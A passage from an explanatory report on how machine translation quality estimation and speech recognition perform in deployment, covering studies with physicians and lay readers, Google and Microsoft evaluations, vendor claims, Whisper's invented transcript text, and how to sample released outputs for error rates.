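The physicians who saw the label were relying on inaccurate ratings. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, COMET-QE labelled two as consistent with the source and five as mostly preserving its meaning, so only two got the lowest label. The thresholds for the labels were based on one bilingual physician's judgements of only 125 sentences from simulated conversations between doctors and patients, a different kind of text. The middle label covered scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from –1 to 1, so a difference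 of about 0.03 could move a translation from the worst label to the best.

The label helped mainly by persuading physicians to hand over good translations, whereas back-translation helped them hold back bad ones. In ordinary use most translations are good. An earlier study cited by Mehandru and colleagues found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Google Translate's Chinese sentences and 2% of its Spanish ones. The label's advantage on an average such as CWA would therefore be even larger in a hospital than in the experiment, but the rare bad translations would still reach patients. The physicians also had more confidence in the label (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6).

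The physicians in the experiment were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient and to ignore legal concerns, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

### Help for readers without the language

Back-translation can also mislead, because the second translation can add an error or hide one. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared it with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, first without help and then with one of the aids. Ten were safe and ten contained a planted error, so guessing would be right half the time.

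One aid was xCOMET's highlights, or the message "AI did not detect any errors" when there were no highlights. Another was a short written assessment by Llama 3 70B, an open LLM. The third was a back-translation. The last was a table of questions about the English text, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, with mismatched answers in a different colour.

| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Trust (1 to 5) |
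|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 3.89 |
| LLM's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.22 |

Ki and colleagues call the third column over-reliance and the fourth under-reliance. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights probably failed because they marked Spanish words for people who couldn't read Spanish.

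The label "under-reliance" is a little unfair to the participants, because if xCOMET missed the planted error, a person who stayed wrong had no good advice to rely on. Over-reliance was highest with the LLM's assessments, which people rated as helpful as the question table. A clearly written assessment of a translation can therefore be persuasive even when it is wrong, and the reader has no way to notice.

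Back-translation looks better here than in the physicians' study, perhaps because an artificial error such as a changed word shows up clearly in English. In both studies, back-translation helped people catch errors that a quality predictor's output did not help them catch. But with most of the aids, people were still worse at spotting bad translations than at confirming good ones.

### Google and Microsoft: a yes/no decision

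Companies usually want to know how much output can skip human editing. Zhou, Chelba and Li (2020) report in *Practical Perspectives on Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* that internal users at Google cared little about predicted edit rates and wanted to know which translations they could use as they were and which needed post-editing. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained predictors to give a yes/no answer and measured recall at 90% precision, which is the share of good sentences the predictor releases without editing when 90% of the sentences it releases are good.

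Researchers tested two versions of a predictor on public WMT data from 2017, counting a sentence as good only if its post-editor had changed nothing. On German–English pharmaceutical text, the predictors released 53% and 49% of the good sentences at 90% precision. On English–German computing text, they released only 19% and 17%. Putting a threshold on the output of a predictor trained to estimate the edit rate worked much worse. On the English–German development data, no threshold gave a precision above 64%.

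Zhou and colleagues estimate from the German–English results that a company whose translations are 75% to 80% correct could release 35% to 50% of its output, and that released sentences with errors would make up 3% to 5% of all its sentences. About one in ten released sentences would therefore still need editing. The estimate is an extrapolation, because only 15% of the test sentences were good. None of these sentences went to readers, so the study did not measure errors in real use.

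Microsoft's data came closer to a real workload. *When less is more in Neural Quality Estimation of Machine Translation* (Shterionov, do Carmo and colleagues, 2019) tested predictors on menu and message text from Microsoft software, translated from English into German and Spanish. The test sets had about 33,000 and 35,000 segments that people had post-edited. The main business measure was throughput, the share of all translated words that a predictor would approve for publication. Microsoft estimated that a perfect predictor would approve 15.5% of German words and 29.3% of Spanish ones.

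| Measure for the best predictor | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Words approved | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| Extra words approved compared with using no QE | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Precision | 40% | 65% |

The share of words approved comes close to Microsoft's ideal, but the precision is low. If precision has its usual meaning here, more than half of the approved German words were in translations that needed more editing than Microsoft allowed. Microsoft's "distance to ideal" is the difference between the actual and ideal shares, so it can be small even if a predictor approves the wrong words. The ideal shares are also low because up to 55% of the words never went through machine translation. Many were reused from earlier human translations, and some, such as marketing text, were too important for it.

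The best predictor, QEBrain, took 62 to 95 times as much computing time to train as the fastest one, so Shterionov and colleagues recommend considering simpler models for large-scale production. Like Google's, their test was offline. They used past post-edits to calculate what the company would have released, and did not track what problems users found in released text.

### What translation companies report

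Accounts from companies that sell or run these systems contain fewer measurements. In the conference talk *Deploying MT Quality Estimation on a large scale*, Tamchyna (2021) described building QE into the translation management system of Memsource (now Phrase), and still treated the future role of QE in translation as an open question.

Four years later, ModelFront, which sells automatic verification of translations, described a more confident use. Its chief executive, Adam Bittlingmayer, told the trade publication Slator that customers automatically verify as many segments as they safely can, and that those segments skip post-editing. Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* presents his comment, a response to the QE4PE findings, as an argument for not distracting translators with highlights. "Safely" is the vendor's word, and to judge it a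 customer would need to know how many of the skipped segments contained errors and who had checked.

Dace Dzeguze of TAUS, another vendor, tells customers to measure this themselves by tracking the percentage of errors that QE misses and people later catch, how closely scores match reviewers' decisions, and how often QE flags segments that reviewers consider acceptable. This advice is sound but limited, because people can only catch errors in segments they look at. If the customer lets high-scoring segments skip review, the percentage of missed errors covers only the segments that QE scored low.

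The European Commission reports that eTranslation, its own translation service, delivered 890 million pages in 2025, up from 19 million in 2017, when it started. EU staff and other users get raw machine translation from it, and the Commission's translators can use the results as a starting point. The figure shows how much unedited output people may now be reading, but it doesn't measure errors. Contest results can't supply that information, because Hämmerl and colleagues found that quality predictors do worse on commercial text.

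### Sentences that Whisper invented

The best-documented failures come from speech recognition, and outside researchers found them. A recogniser sometimes adds a fluent sentence that nobody said, and a reader without the recording has no reason to doubt it.

For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings, which all had human transcripts, came from interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They then checked by hand the recordings where the two runs differed by several words and Whisper's text was longer than the human transcript.

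Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper had invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the sample. The sample was nearly 40 hours long, so that is about one recording for every 13 minutes of audio. When one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." It ended its transcript of a Cinderella retelling with "Thank you for watching!" They judged that 38% of the invented passages were harmful. Some described violence, and others gave people false names, relationships or illnesses.

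The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. An operator could use the first part of the method, running every recording twice, without a reference. But differences between runs also include ordinary mishearings, and the researchers needed the human transcripts to tell those from invented text.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers, a significant difference. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that long pauses are the cause, since Whisper may turn background noise into words. The recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech 41% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. But they were also twice as long on average, so per minute of audio Whisper invented text slightly less often for people with aphasia, about once every 15 minutes compared with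 once every 11. The rate per recording still matters more to a speaker, because it measures how often something they said was transcribed with invented text.

Pauses would be a poor warning sign of invented text. Recordings whose transcripts contained it were silent for 29% of their length, compared with 26% for the rest. In the paper's statistical model, an increase in silence from 15% to 41% raises the odds of invented text by only about 28%.

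When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update, Whisper still added text to 12 of them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI added none, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had chosen the recordings on which it failed, so the test left out recordings on which only another service would fail.

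Later work does not support that conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which presents a recogniser for whispered speech, tested four other recognisers on noise recordings where the correct output was no text. Those four produced text for 25% to 36% of the files, and the new recogniser for 4.5%. Some recognisers may also pick up the fault from another recogniser's output during training. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from Whisper's transcripts.

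Whisper still writes text for some audio without speech. Barański and colleagues (2025) studied how the type and length of a sound affect this in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that they got text from Whisper large-v3 for 40.3% of their non-speech inputs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) got text from the same model for 86.9% of theirs in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test recordings, so neither figure predicts how often a real transcript will contain invented text.

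There are partial remedies. Barański and colleagues listed the phrases Whisper most often invents, so that a program can remove them. This suits stock phrases such as thanks to viewers, but it can't catch a new sentence about somebody's illness. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal vectors contain information about whether it is about to invent text. By shifting these vectors, they cut large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The same information could in principle be used to warn readers.

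### Errors that nobody has counted

None of these reports from organisations gives an error rate for outputs that skipped human review, since companies release segments unchecked to avoid paying someone to look at them. The closest figure comes from the study of Dutch children's reading described earlier, in which 11 of the 651 transcripts accepted without checking on one test set were wrong. But those were research recordings that already had correct transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues' audit also used archived interviews, so it shows that Whisper can invent sentences but not how many have ended up in medical notes or captions.

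An operator could fill the gap by having people check a random sample of released outputs. If reviewers find no serious errors in n outputs, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1% of released outputs contain a serious error takes about 300 checks with no serious errors, and showing fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. As with calibration, each language and type of text needs its own sample.
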